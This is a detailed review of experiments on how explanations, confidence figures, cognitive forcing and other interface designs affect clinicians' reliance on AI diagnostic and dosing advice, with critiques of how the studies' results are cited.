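The AI suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors chose using the data alone, and by 85 ml an hour when it came with an explanation. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without an explanation. The AI influenced what doctors prescribed, but explaining its suggestion did not increase that influence. This counts against the idea that explanations are persuasive, at least for this kind of explanation. Sepsis has no agreed correct dose, so the experiment can't show whether the doctors were right to change their prescriptions.

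Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the result. The suggestion alone may have already persuaded most of the doctors who were open to persuasion, leaving the explanation nothing to add. This is possible, but the doctors were not enthusiastic about such a system, with trainees averaging 2.55 and senior doctors 2.16 on a five-point scale of how likely they were to use one. Repeated, demanding decisions may instead have led doctors to settle early on a rule about whether to use the explanations and stick to it.

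The explanation was probably also too crude. It listed the measurements that made the patient typical of the group the software had assigned them to, but gave no reason why patients in that group should receive a particular dose. Some doctors found the listed features physiologically implausible. A better explanation might have influenced the doctors more, though it would not necessarily have improved their decisions. The doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness do not help in judging this, because they did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice.

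*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations can help clinicians recognize a faulty model. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. They first diagnosed two patients without AI and then six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased model made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to also see explanations, in the form of heat maps on the chest X-rays.

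The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biases, in which a model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The heat maps showed that the models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in these patients, so a clinician could in principle have seen that something was wrong.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
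|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 percentage points | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased | −11.3 percentage points | −9.1 percentage points |

These changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have undone more than half of the loss in accuracy or made it slightly worse. Afroogh and colleagues cite the 9.1-point fall as evidence against explanations, without mentioning that accuracy fell further when clinicians had none. The experiment shows that the heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from the biased model's errors, but not that they caused harm.

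Here too, the form of the explanation may be partly to blame. A heat map marks a place on an image, but the clinician has to work out what the model found there. To detect the bias, a clinician had to notice red shading over bone, connect bone density with age, and realise that the model was using age as a shortcut. A sentence stating that the prediction depended mainly on the patient's age might have been much easier to challenge, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test one. Heat maps are also often inaccurate. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a comparison in which they were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays.

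Heat maps have also added little in other studies. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

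Together, the clinical experiments support only half of the view. They give good reason to doubt that feature lists and heat maps help clinicians catch errors, but much less reason to think that these explanations persuade clinicians to accept wrong advice they would otherwise have rejected. The first finding may be enough for a hospital deciding whether to rely on these explanations as a safeguard, because explanations that have no effect do not protect against wrong advice.

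### Testing behaviour instead

Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the field should stop trying to earn users' trust with post hoc explanations. Afroogh's co-authors include Ghassemi and researchers from both the antidepressant and the intensive-care experiments. They want qualified experts to check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and then certify it for use. They compare this to paracetamol (acetaminophen), which doctors have prescribed for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical testing showed that it was effective. Under this proposal, developers could still use explanation methods to find faults in their models, and researchers could still study how the models work.

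Cinà and colleagues call this a false choice, because a hospital can test a system thoroughly and also show explanations. They point out that clinical trials are slow and expensive, and often involve patients who differ from those in ordinary practice. Explanations could help developers discard an implausible model before a trial begins, and could help clinicians notice problems that appear after it ends. They also reject the comparison with drugs, arguing that only specialists may operate X-ray machines because complex equipment can fail in ways its users need to understand.

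Their case is convincing for developers, who have the time and training to investigate a suspicious pattern, but less so for clinicians on a ward. In Jabbour's study, the biased model made participants less accurate even though they had heat maps that pointed to irrelevant features. Cinà and colleagues recommend better training, and compare the misuse of explanations with researchers' misuse of p-values, which has not led science to abandon significance tests. But researchers have misunderstood significance tests for decades, so the comparison gives little reason to expect that training will solve the problem.

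Certifying a system's overall accuracy does not identify which of its recommendations are wrong. Ghassemi partly addressed this limitation in the 2020 talk by arguing that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because it learned from a different population. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* similarly treats finding error-prone cases as a matter of measuring performance, which does not require explaining how the model works. In the sepsis example, a note that the system often gives false alarms in the first three days after surgery would give the doctor a specific reason for caution, but it would not settle whether this patient had sepsis.

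Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues agree that explanations rarely influence real work, but they blame unclear goals and the lack of methods for building explanations into how people make decisions. They want researchers to fix these problems rather than give up on explanations.

Whichever side is right, testing the algorithm alone would not show whether it improves clinicians' decisions. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians would have scored 0.667 if they had always followed the simulated system's top recommendation. They scored 0.356 with its advice, almost exactly what they had scored without it. Many of them hardly used the advice, and those who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time.

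## The view that explanations fail because they are not designed around clinicians

The antidepressant, intensive-care and chest X-ray experiments tested explanations that existing software could already produce, such as lists of features and heat maps. Many researchers in human-computer interaction think the results were disappointing because nobody had designed these explanations for a clinician with a few minutes and a patient waiting. They want developers to study how clinicians use explanations and redesign the interface to suit clinicians' needs, rather than abandon explanations.

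The history of the technology supports this view. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, point out that engineers developed most current explanation methods to find faults in their own models. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cite a review of 213 heart studies that used such methods. Researchers did not evaluate the explanations in almost half of the studies, and they asked health professionals about them in only 11%.

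Some of the failures described so far also look like design faults. The intensive-care explanations gave no reason for the dose, and the short list in the balance study left out the patient's history. A designer could fix either fault without changing the algorithm.

### How designers learn what clinicians need

In a think-aloud session, a participant uses the tool on a realistic task and says what they are thinking while a researcher watches. This can reveal problems that would not show up in a score, such as when a doctor misreads a chart but still reaches the right answer. However, people may read more carefully than usual when someone is listening.

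In co-design, future users sketch or alter the interface themselves instead of only commenting on a finished one. Designers also build a rough prototype, watch people use it, then repeatedly revise and retest it, because a correction can create a new problem.

In *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) combined these steps to design explanations for a system that diagnoses children's health problems. They first studied the setting where doctors would use it. They then asked experienced paediatricians to rate the importance of 20 kinds of information in seven situations, including one in which the system's diagnosis conflicted with their own. They used the answers to develop reusable screen designs, which they tested with paediatricians in a mock-up.

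### Why clinicians skipped or misapplied explanations

In *Explainable recommendation*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021) used a think-aloud study to find out why explanations so often fail to calibrate trust. Eight doctors and eight pharmacists, recruited through British cancer departments, each worked through ten cases, checking prescriptions with a mock-up of an AI tool. The tool recommended approving or rejecting the prescription, sometimes wrongly, and the participant decided whether to agree.

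The cases covered five kinds of explanation: feature weights, global explanations, counterfactuals, similar past cases and confidence figures. The researchers wanted to find problems common to all explanations, so they counted a behaviour as an error only if it occurred with all five kinds. They found ten errors and divided them into two groups.

| Group | Error | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
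| Skipping | Lack of curiosity | Expected to learn nothing from the explanation |
| Skipping | Perceived goal impediment | Saw the explanation as an interruption to the task |
| Skipping | Redundant information | Thought it repeated facts they already had |
| Skipping | Perceived complexity | Avoided long explanations |
| Skipping | Lack of domain context | Could not relate it to their clinical knowledge |
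| Misapplying | Misinterpretation | Drew a wrong conclusion from it |
| Misapplying | Confirmatory search | Looked for information that supported their first opinion |
| Misapplying | Rushed understanding | Believed they understood the AI better than they did |
| Misapplying | Habit formation | Gradually stopped reading the details |
| Misapplying | Mistrust | Doubted that the explanation was correct |

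One pharmacist skipped an explanation, saying "I did not feel that could add something new to me". Another overlooked one that seemed similar to the last. These habits formed within an hour, which is worrying for a tool that someone might use dozens of times a day.

Some of these behaviours are not clearly errors. A pharmacist who knows that two drugs interact loses nothing by skipping a sentence about it. One doctor in the mistrust group reasonably wondered whether an experienced pharmacist had checked the explanation. The paper does not report how often each error occurred or how many wrong recommendations it led participants to accept, so designers cannot tell from it which errors do the most harm.

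In the second phase, eight other doctors each joined one of two online co-design sessions of about two hours. They heard about the errors, discussed the tool, sketched their own interfaces for 40 minutes and criticised one another's ideas. One doctor drew a short summary that opened into a fuller explanation. Others wanted to combine all the smoking data into one value, hide any reason that contributed less than 15%, or exclude similar cases from before 2010 because treatment had since changed.

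These ideas would affect reliance in different ways. One doctor proposed a warning that the patient's record was incomplete, which would give users a specific reason to doubt the recommendation. Another proposed a label stating that medical experts had validated the explanation, to "make people trust" it. That label would not help users tell right advice from wrong, because it would look the same beside both. Hiding the smaller reasons would make the display quicker to read, but users could miss an odd one that revealed a mistake.

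Naiseh and colleagues drew five principles from the two phases. Designers should engage users with the explanation, disrupt their habits, guide their attention to the important parts, add friction and support learning. To disrupt habits, a designer could show the explanation before the recommendation. Adding friction means slowing users down, for instance by warning someone who has barely looked at the explanation. Cognitive forcing, which makes users think before they accept advice, is a form of friction.

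The principles partly conflict with what the participants wanted, because many of their sketches were meant to help them finish faster and friction would slow them down. Naiseh and colleagues acknowledge that users may resent the obstruction and reject the explanations. They also warn that letting users customise an explanation could bias their judgement. They did not test whether any of the designs improved trust calibration, so the principles are best treated as proposals for experiments.

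### Explaining only the surprises

Lack of time was an even greater concern for American primary care clinicians, whose appointments average about 20 minutes. In 2021, Jacobs, He and colleagues, in *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, asked them to help design a tool for choosing antidepressants. Several of the researchers had worked on the experiment in which AI recommendations failed to improve these choices. Ten clinicians commented on a first prototype and eight on a second, and four took part in both rounds.

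The first prototype predicted how likely a patient was to stop treatment early and showed which drugs suited their medical history. It also had a chart of the features behind its predictions. Clinicians saw little use for the chart, and one said the features felt "a little random". They rarely brought up trust themselves. When the researchers asked, they said they would decide once whether to trust the tool, based on clinical trials, a medical society's endorsement or their colleagues' experience. They had no time to reconsider the question for every patient.

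The team replaced the chart with a link to information about how researchers had validated the model. For patients at high risk of stopping treatment, the new version suggested steps such as an earlier follow-up visit. It also let clinicians compare drugs side by side and add symptoms missing from the record.

In the second round, the prototype predicted a high risk of stopping treatment for a patient whom one clinician considered a "relatively bread and butter" case. It also listed nortriptyline, an older antidepressant, as a suitable choice, although one participant would not normally consider it even as a third option. When the output conflicted with their knowledge or with guidelines, most clinicians were confused and abandoned the recommendation, but in these cases they did want to know more.

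Jacobs and colleagues therefore recommend explanations on demand that show how and why a recommendation departs from standard care. For nortriptyline, the explanation might be that guidelines put other drugs first but this patient also has migraines, which nortriptyline can help prevent. This would take no time in routine cases and could stop a clinician from rejecting a good but unfamiliar suggestion.

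It would not, however, help a patient who needs an exception to the guideline when the system recommends the standard drug. Neither deciding once whether to trust a tool nor certifying its overall accuracy identifies its individual errors. Jacobs and colleagues recognise this, and say that developers must work out in advance when the system is likely to err and perhaps hide it in those situations. They did not build the on-demand explanations or measure whether clinicians using either prototype chose better drugs.

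### What clinicians asked for in 2026

Clinicians made similar requests in more recent interviews. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports the views of seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units on a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. Ten of the fourteen wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in blood pressure, instead of routine facts such as how long the patient had been in hospital. Nine wanted the patient's history and other illnesses taken into account. Seven preferred short, optional explanations, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was and whether it might be biased.

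The interviewers also showed participants two explanation methods that gave different reasons for the same alert. The participants were not very concerned, because they would examine the patient anyway and might reach the same decision from different evidence. But every alert in the exercise was correct, so the study can't show whether conflicting reasons for a false alarm would have concerned them more.

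The paper concludes that explanations matter most when clinicians are deciding whether a new tool is useful. It also concludes that clinicians need explanations less as they gain experience with the tool and see that its predictions are accurate, especially if they are already experts. This is plausible, since people ask fewer questions of a colleague whose judgement has proved sound. However, none of the 14 participants had used decision support with AI (11 had used only decision support without it, and three had used only paper charts), so they were predicting how their needs would change.

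If the prediction is right, relying on explanations to catch errors is also a problem. Clinicians would read them closely at first and then stop, so they could easily miss a rare mistake by a trusted system. The pharmacist who overlooked an explanation because it resembled the last one had already begun to do this.

Haas and colleagues compared three types of explanation in interviews with 15 German health professionals, 12 of them cardiologists. The explanations accompanied a prototype that used seven laboratory values to predict whether a patient's heart failure was about to worsen. Participants saw a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals, and an "anchor", a rule stating the conditions that led to the prediction. Twelve of the 15 ranked the bar chart first, mainly because it gave a quick overview. Many thought the anchor was superficial.

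The American primary care clinicians had found this general kind of chart useless. The content probably made the difference. The cardiologists routinely interpreted these seven blood values, while the American chart listed codes from the patient's electronic record that happened to predict whether the patient would stop treatment. The contrast supports designing explanations with their intended users, because a chart that helps one group may mean little to another.

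But part of the chart's appeal was that it agreed with clinicians' own reasoning, a kind of appeal that Bussone and colleagues had warned could increase over-reliance. Ten of the German clinicians commented on this agreement, and one said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Some participants also misunderstood the displays, for example by reading separate counterfactuals as steps in a sequence. Haas and colleagues suggest a layered design, with a simple overview and optional detail, but did not test one.

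### Four ways to explain the same wrong diagnosis

The case of the 22-year-old student from the balance study shows how these requests could change what a doctor sees. The prototype wrongly suggested, with 81% certainty, that she had a vestibular schwannoma, a benign tumour. The wording in the table is invented, but the four displays show kinds of information from the list that Schoonderwoerd and colleagues gave to paediatricians.

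| Display | What the screen might show | How the doctor could use it |
|---|---|---|
| List of inputs | "Falls, tinnitus, vomiting, 65 units of alcohol a week, small steps when walking" | Check that the system has the right facts |
| Evidence against | "Uncommon at age 22. Heavy drinking can also cause falls, vomiting and an unsteady walk." | Consider alcohol as the cause |
| Defined confidence figure | "Of every 100 specialist-clinic patients with this score, 81 had a schwannoma." | Ask whether the figure applies in general practice |
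| Statement of limits | "Developed with specialist-clinic patients. Not tested on heavy drinkers." | Give the suggestion less weight for this patient |

The list of inputs could reveal a typing error, but otherwise it gives the doctor no reason to doubt the diagnosis. The evidence against the diagnosis is more useful because it directs attention to the drinking, which could also explain most of the symptoms. But if a 22-year-old did have a schwannoma, the screen would still describe the tumour as uncommon at that age, and the doctor might reject a correct diagnosis.

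The confidence figure depends on how common the disease is among the patients used to calculate it. Suppose 10% of dizzy patients at the specialist clinic have a schwannoma, compared with 0.5% in general practice. At the clinic, the odds of a schwannoma start at 1 to 9. A probability of 81% means odds of 81 to 19, so the student's findings multiply the odds by about 38. In general practice, the odds start at 1 to 199, and multiplying them by 38 gives a probability of about 16%.

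The same findings would therefore justify a figure of 81% in one setting and 16% in the other, assuming they are equally informative in both. A doctor who sees only "81%" cannot know that the figure depends on the setting. Defining the figure and stating the system's limits would at least warn the doctor that it might not apply to this patient. The 81% in the study was random, so defining it could not have made it useful.

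### What happened when researchers measured decisions

One objection is that clinicians may ask for information that does not improve their decisions, because they might ignore it or like a display that misleads them. The think-aloud and co-design studies and the 2026 interviews don't resolve this objection, because they report comments and preferences without showing whether people made better decisions. Three other studies measured what clinicians did with the advice.

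Panigutti and colleagues asked 28 health workers, 20 of them nurses, to estimate the chance that a patient would soon have a heart attack. The participants gave one estimate from the patient's history and another after seeing the system's prediction. Each person did this for two patients, once with an explanation and once without. The explanation highlighted the past diagnoses that had influenced the prediction and summarised them in words. The researchers then calculated the weight of advice:

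**Weight of advice** = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |system's prediction − first estimate|

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The system's prediction always counted as 100%, so someone who moved from 40% to 58.6% would have a weight of 0.31 (18.6 ÷ 60). The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one (p = 0.002).

Participants did not like the explanation much. One doctor said it made the decision "more of a lengthy and arduous process", and ratings of trust were no higher with it than without it. It still influenced them, so designers cannot judge an explanation's effect on decisions from how satisfied people are with it. Because all the predictions were correct, the extra influence improved the estimates. The experiment can't show whether the same explanation would also have made people accept wrong predictions.

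Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, did include wrong advice. They also came closer to testing the design view, because user experience designers and oncologists had developed one of the charts together over several rounds. The tool, CORONET, gives cancer patients with COVID-19 a severity score from 0 to 3 and recommends hospital admission for scores above 1.

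The 23 participants first judged five invented patients with only the model's recommendation and score, then five more with two charts added. One chart compared the patient with everyone in the training data, including those for whom the model had been wrong. The other showed how much each feature contributed to the score. Beforehand, 21 of the participants had said that an explanation of each recommendation was important, but the charts did not significantly change their trust, satisfaction or understanding of the model.

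Each set of five included one patient whom CORONET wrongly recommended sending home. The tool considered only the severity of COVID-19, but both patients needed admission because of recent chemotherapy. Of the 23 participants, 15 (65%) followed the wrong advice with the score alone, and 11 (48%) followed it with the charts. The charts might have helped, but the difference is only four people. The wrong advice also concerned a different patient each time, and everyone saw the cases in the same order, so the second error might have been easier to spot.

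Decision times are also hard to interpret. When participants agreed with the tool, they took a median of 48 seconds with the score alone and 38 seconds with the charts. When they disagreed, the median rose from 61 to 84 seconds, though not statistically significantly. Wysocki and colleagues suspect that the charts reassured people who already agreed, which would be a form of confirmation bias, but acknowledge that participants may have become faster with practice or lost interest.

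Eighteen participants said the chart showing feature contributions was easy enough to read. But neither chart indicated that the tool did not account for emergencies caused by cancer treatment. A sentence about this limit might have done more to prevent the two errors than a clearer chart, though the study did not test adding one.

Other evidence suggests that such a sentence would not always be enough. Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, gave 32 American physicians 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. For each patient, the physicians chose between two treatments, called red and blue. They received the evidence in stages and could change their choice after each one:

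1. Results from a simulated clinical trial, which always favoured red, and a note on whether the patient would have qualified for it
2. A simulated AI model's predictions for this particular patient
3. Information on how well the model had performed and whether its training data included similar patients
4. For three of the patients, a check of whether the model could reproduce the trial's results

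For one patient, the model predicted no survival benefit from red and worse side effects. After seeing this prediction, 28 of the 32 physicians switched to blue, before they had seen any information about the model's quality.

Another patient, in scenario K, would not have qualified for the trial, and the model's training data included nobody similar. At the second stage, 23 physicians switched to blue. At the third stage they learned that the training data did not fit the patient, and their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice again. For a similar patient with a lung disease, nine did. Telling physicians about the model's limits therefore affected some decisions, but it reliably affected only their confidence.

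Some physicians also misread the statement. In interviews about scenario K, one dismissed it as a disclaimer because the model had performed well in testing. Another said that the warning "gives me more confidence because it's being honest about it". The physicians' confidence rose when the model passed the check at the fourth stage and fell when it failed, but 20 of the 32 were unsure what the check involved or described it incorrectly.

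Staying with blue in scenario K was not clearly a mistake, because the trial did not apply to this patient either. The warning may also have had less effect because the physicians learned about the model's limits only after making a choice with its help. Hussain and colleagues suggest making clinicians review the model's quality before they can see its predictions, but they did not compare that order with the one they used.

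## The view that the decision process matters more than the explanation

Hussain and colleagues suggested changing when physicians see information about a model's quality. Other researchers think timing matters in general, and that what clinicians do before and just after they see a recommendation affects their reliance on it more than the explanation's content does.

The main argument for this view is that checking explanations takes effort. To catch an error with an explanation, a doctor has to read it, compare it with the patient and judge whether it makes sense, perhaps dozens of times a day. Most people instead form a general impression of the system and follow or ignore its advice accordingly, and even an excellent explanation can't help a doctor who doesn't study it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking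 the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. These results support the argument but also limit it, because an explanation that is quick to check may help without any change to the decision process.

Seeing a recommendation can change how a doctor examines a patient. A doctor who reads "82% probability of sepsis" before examining a woman with a fever and a fast pulse may look for signs of infection and give less thought to pain as a cause of the fast pulse. Writing down two possible causes before seeing the recommendation gives the doctor something to compare it with.

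Clinicians may not notice that they are thinking less. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The paper accepts that ambiguity and time pressure are part of clinical work, but argues that designers can choose whether an interface encourages clinicians to accept advice or to check it independently.

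### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing, or making users think before they accept advice, has precedents in medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors who are about to settle on a first impression. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions for AI advice:

- **Answer first.** The user makes a decision alone, then sees the advice and can change the decision.
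- **Wait.** A message says that the AI is processing the image, and the advice appears after 30 seconds.
- **Ask.** The advice stays hidden until the user clicks a button to see it.

The explanation was the same as in an ordinary interface, so only the timing and the user's control over it differed.

The participants were 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, rather than clinicians. They looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI gave the right advice for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

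| Result | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals where the advice was wrong. When the advice was right, the averages imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% with ordinary explanations to 67% with forcing. This loss was much smaller than the gain on wrong advice, so forcing probably did help people tell right advice from wrong. But overall accuracy hardly changed, because correct advice was three times as common. The three versions of forcing did not differ detectably, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

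Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but were only slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5), and that difference was not significant. A correlation gives clearer evidence of dislike, as people handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort, but the evidence that they differ from other people is weak. The share who followed wrong advice fell from 77% to 57% among people who enjoy mental effort and from 50% to 37% among the others. The second drop was not statistically significant, but both were relative reductions of about a quarter.

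The evidence from clinicians is less encouraging. The doctors and students in Friedman's 1999 experiment gave their own diagnoses first, yet they still abandoned about 15% of their correct ones after consulting the system. Researchers often need a first answer to see whether advice changed someone's mind, as in the answer-first arm of Xu's dermatology experiments. Asking for that answer is itself a forcing step, so such studies may underestimate over-reliance in ordinary use, where the advice appears immediately.

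*AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports mixed results from teaching cognitive forcing without AI. A mnemonic checklist improved medical students' decisions in one study, but training in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors in another.

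In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared six interface features in a study of meal planning for diabetes. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions, first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with one of the features. When the AI was wrong, participants gave up a correct answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%), even though they had answered first. Showing the AI's confidence improved accuracy (p = 0.004). Asking participants for feedback, or having the AI ask them questions, encouraged reflection but did not significantly improve accuracy. With only 18 people per feature, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but its results do not support the idea that more reflection leads to better decisions.

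### Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that cognitive forcing keeps the basic fault of ordinary decision support. The system still gives one answer and defends it, only later. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which offers evidence for and against the user's own ideas. The paper illustrates this with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions:

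1. The tool sets aside the unlikely diagnoses, leaving three of the seven possibilities: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis.
2. The doctor selects one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma.
3. The screen lists the evidence for it (the lesion's colour and position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour).
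4. The doctor can examine the other two in the same way, and then decides.

This is close to what clinicians in the 2015 balance study asked for, which was signs against a diagnosis and a list of alternatives. Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Miller therefore objects to designs that treat a doctor's intuition as a fault to suppress.

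Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version based on weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a finding supports or undermines a hypothesis:

**Weight of evidence** = log (probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the finding if it is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose that 60% of basal cell carcinomas and 20% of other lesions bleed, and that 10% of basal cell carcinomas and 40% of other lesions itch. Bleeding then has a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1, and itching has a weight of ln 0.25, or about −1.4. If the findings are independent, a lesion that bleeds and itches is slightly less likely to be a carcinoma than it was before the doctor knew about either.

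In their experiments, people made more accurate decisions with this approach than with a recommendation. They also relied on the system less, and under-reliance rose slightly. Doctors can still over-rely on the tool when it gives no recommendation. If it leaves the true diagnosis off the shortlist in the first step, a doctor who trusts the shortlist may never consider that diagnosis.

Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that evaluative AI will probably take more mental effort. Miller recommends it for infrequent, important decisions when there is time to explore the options. A skin cancer clinic could meet those conditions, but a ward where sepsis warnings appear all day would not.

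### Adapting support to the user's trust

A system could instead intervene only when a clinician trusts it too much or too little. *Adjust for Trust* tested this with doctors, who each diagnosed 30 invented patients. For each patient, the doctor chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and confidence figure, and made a final choice. The doctor then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

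These ratings were related to both kinds of error. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers then chose what to display based on the doctor's latest trust rating. If trust was below 5, the doctor saw a short argument for the AI's diagnosis. If trust was above 8, the doctor saw reasons why the diagnosis might be wrong. Each experimental group had 20 doctors. The researchers also ran parallel tests with lay people answering science questions.

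Across these tests, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and accuracy rose by 10% to 19%. Counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% when trust was high, and accuracy rose by 8% to 20%. The sum of the two error rates also fell, so one error did not simply replace the other.

Showing explanations for every case worked less well, and showing supporting explanations every time made the doctors less accurate. This is the best evidence for the view that process matters, because the same kind of explanation helped or harmed depending on when it appeared. However, people who received a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision, so some of the benefit may have come from the delay. The delay can't explain all of it, because people who always received explanations benefited less.

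The researchers tested a pause without an explanation only on lay people. Making them wait ten seconds after seeing the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Showing them a message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

This method would be hard to use on a ward. Doctors can't rate their trust after every warning, and they rarely learn immediately whether the advice was right. The researchers tried to estimate trust from earlier decisions and outcomes, but none of their estimation methods scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 for detecting moments of low or high trust. The method also responds to the doctor's trust rather than the quality of the advice, so it would show a trusting doctor reasons to doubt a correct diagnosis as well as a wrong one.

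### Showing or learning a track record

Clinicians could also judge advice by how often the system has been right before, either overall or on similar past cases.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared these kinds of information in an experiment with 272 lay Americans. Participants read about a person's age, education and work, and judged whether the person earned more than $80,000 a year. They made 40 judgements and received feedback after each. The AI was right 80% of the time. The researchers estimated the AI's accuracy on similar people by training a second model to group cases by where the AI tended to succeed or fail.

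Participants were right 78.0% of the time without AI and 79.0% of the time when they saw its prediction. The figure was 79.6% when they also saw the AI's overall accuracy, 82.5% when they instead saw its confidence in each prediction, and 81.5% when they instead saw its accuracy on similar people. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI.

Half of the AI's errors came with an appropriately low confidence figure, and half with a misleadingly high one. The next table compares people who saw either figure with people who saw only the prediction. An odds ratio above 1 means that those who saw a figure were more likely to follow the prediction.

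| Prediction | Figure shown | Odds ratio with similar-case accuracy | Odds ratio with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | High or low | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Wrong | Low | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Wrong | High | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Showing either a confidence figure or similar-case accuracy improved discrimination overall, because people followed more of the correct predictions without following significantly more of the wrong ones. But both also made people more likely to follow a wrong prediction when the figure was high. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) uses this experiment to advise on tools for physicians, and describes similar-case accuracy as especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident". The original results do not support this. Similar-case accuracy may have misled people less than a confidence figure did, but the difference was not significant, and similar-case accuracy still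 misled them more than showing no figure.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors can learn from experience that a system is unreliable. In two experiments, 223 doctors each saw 60 invented patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect on both groups.

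| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness in "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
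| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices made the labels look accurate. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, because more of the "highly sensitive" patients received the drug. To discover the mistake, a doctor had to compare the two groups using only patients who had received it. The evidence was clearer in the second experiment, where doctors left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated and saw most of them recover anyway. They still rated the useless drug at 47 out of 100 for that group.

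Some doctors may have misunderstood the rating scale. In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. But this misunderstanding would not explain why the ratings differed between the labels. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label could have been sensible, since the doctors knew nothing else about the disease and had no warning that the AI might be wrong. The experiments also had no comparison group with labels from another source, so the results don't show that doctors defer to AI in particular.

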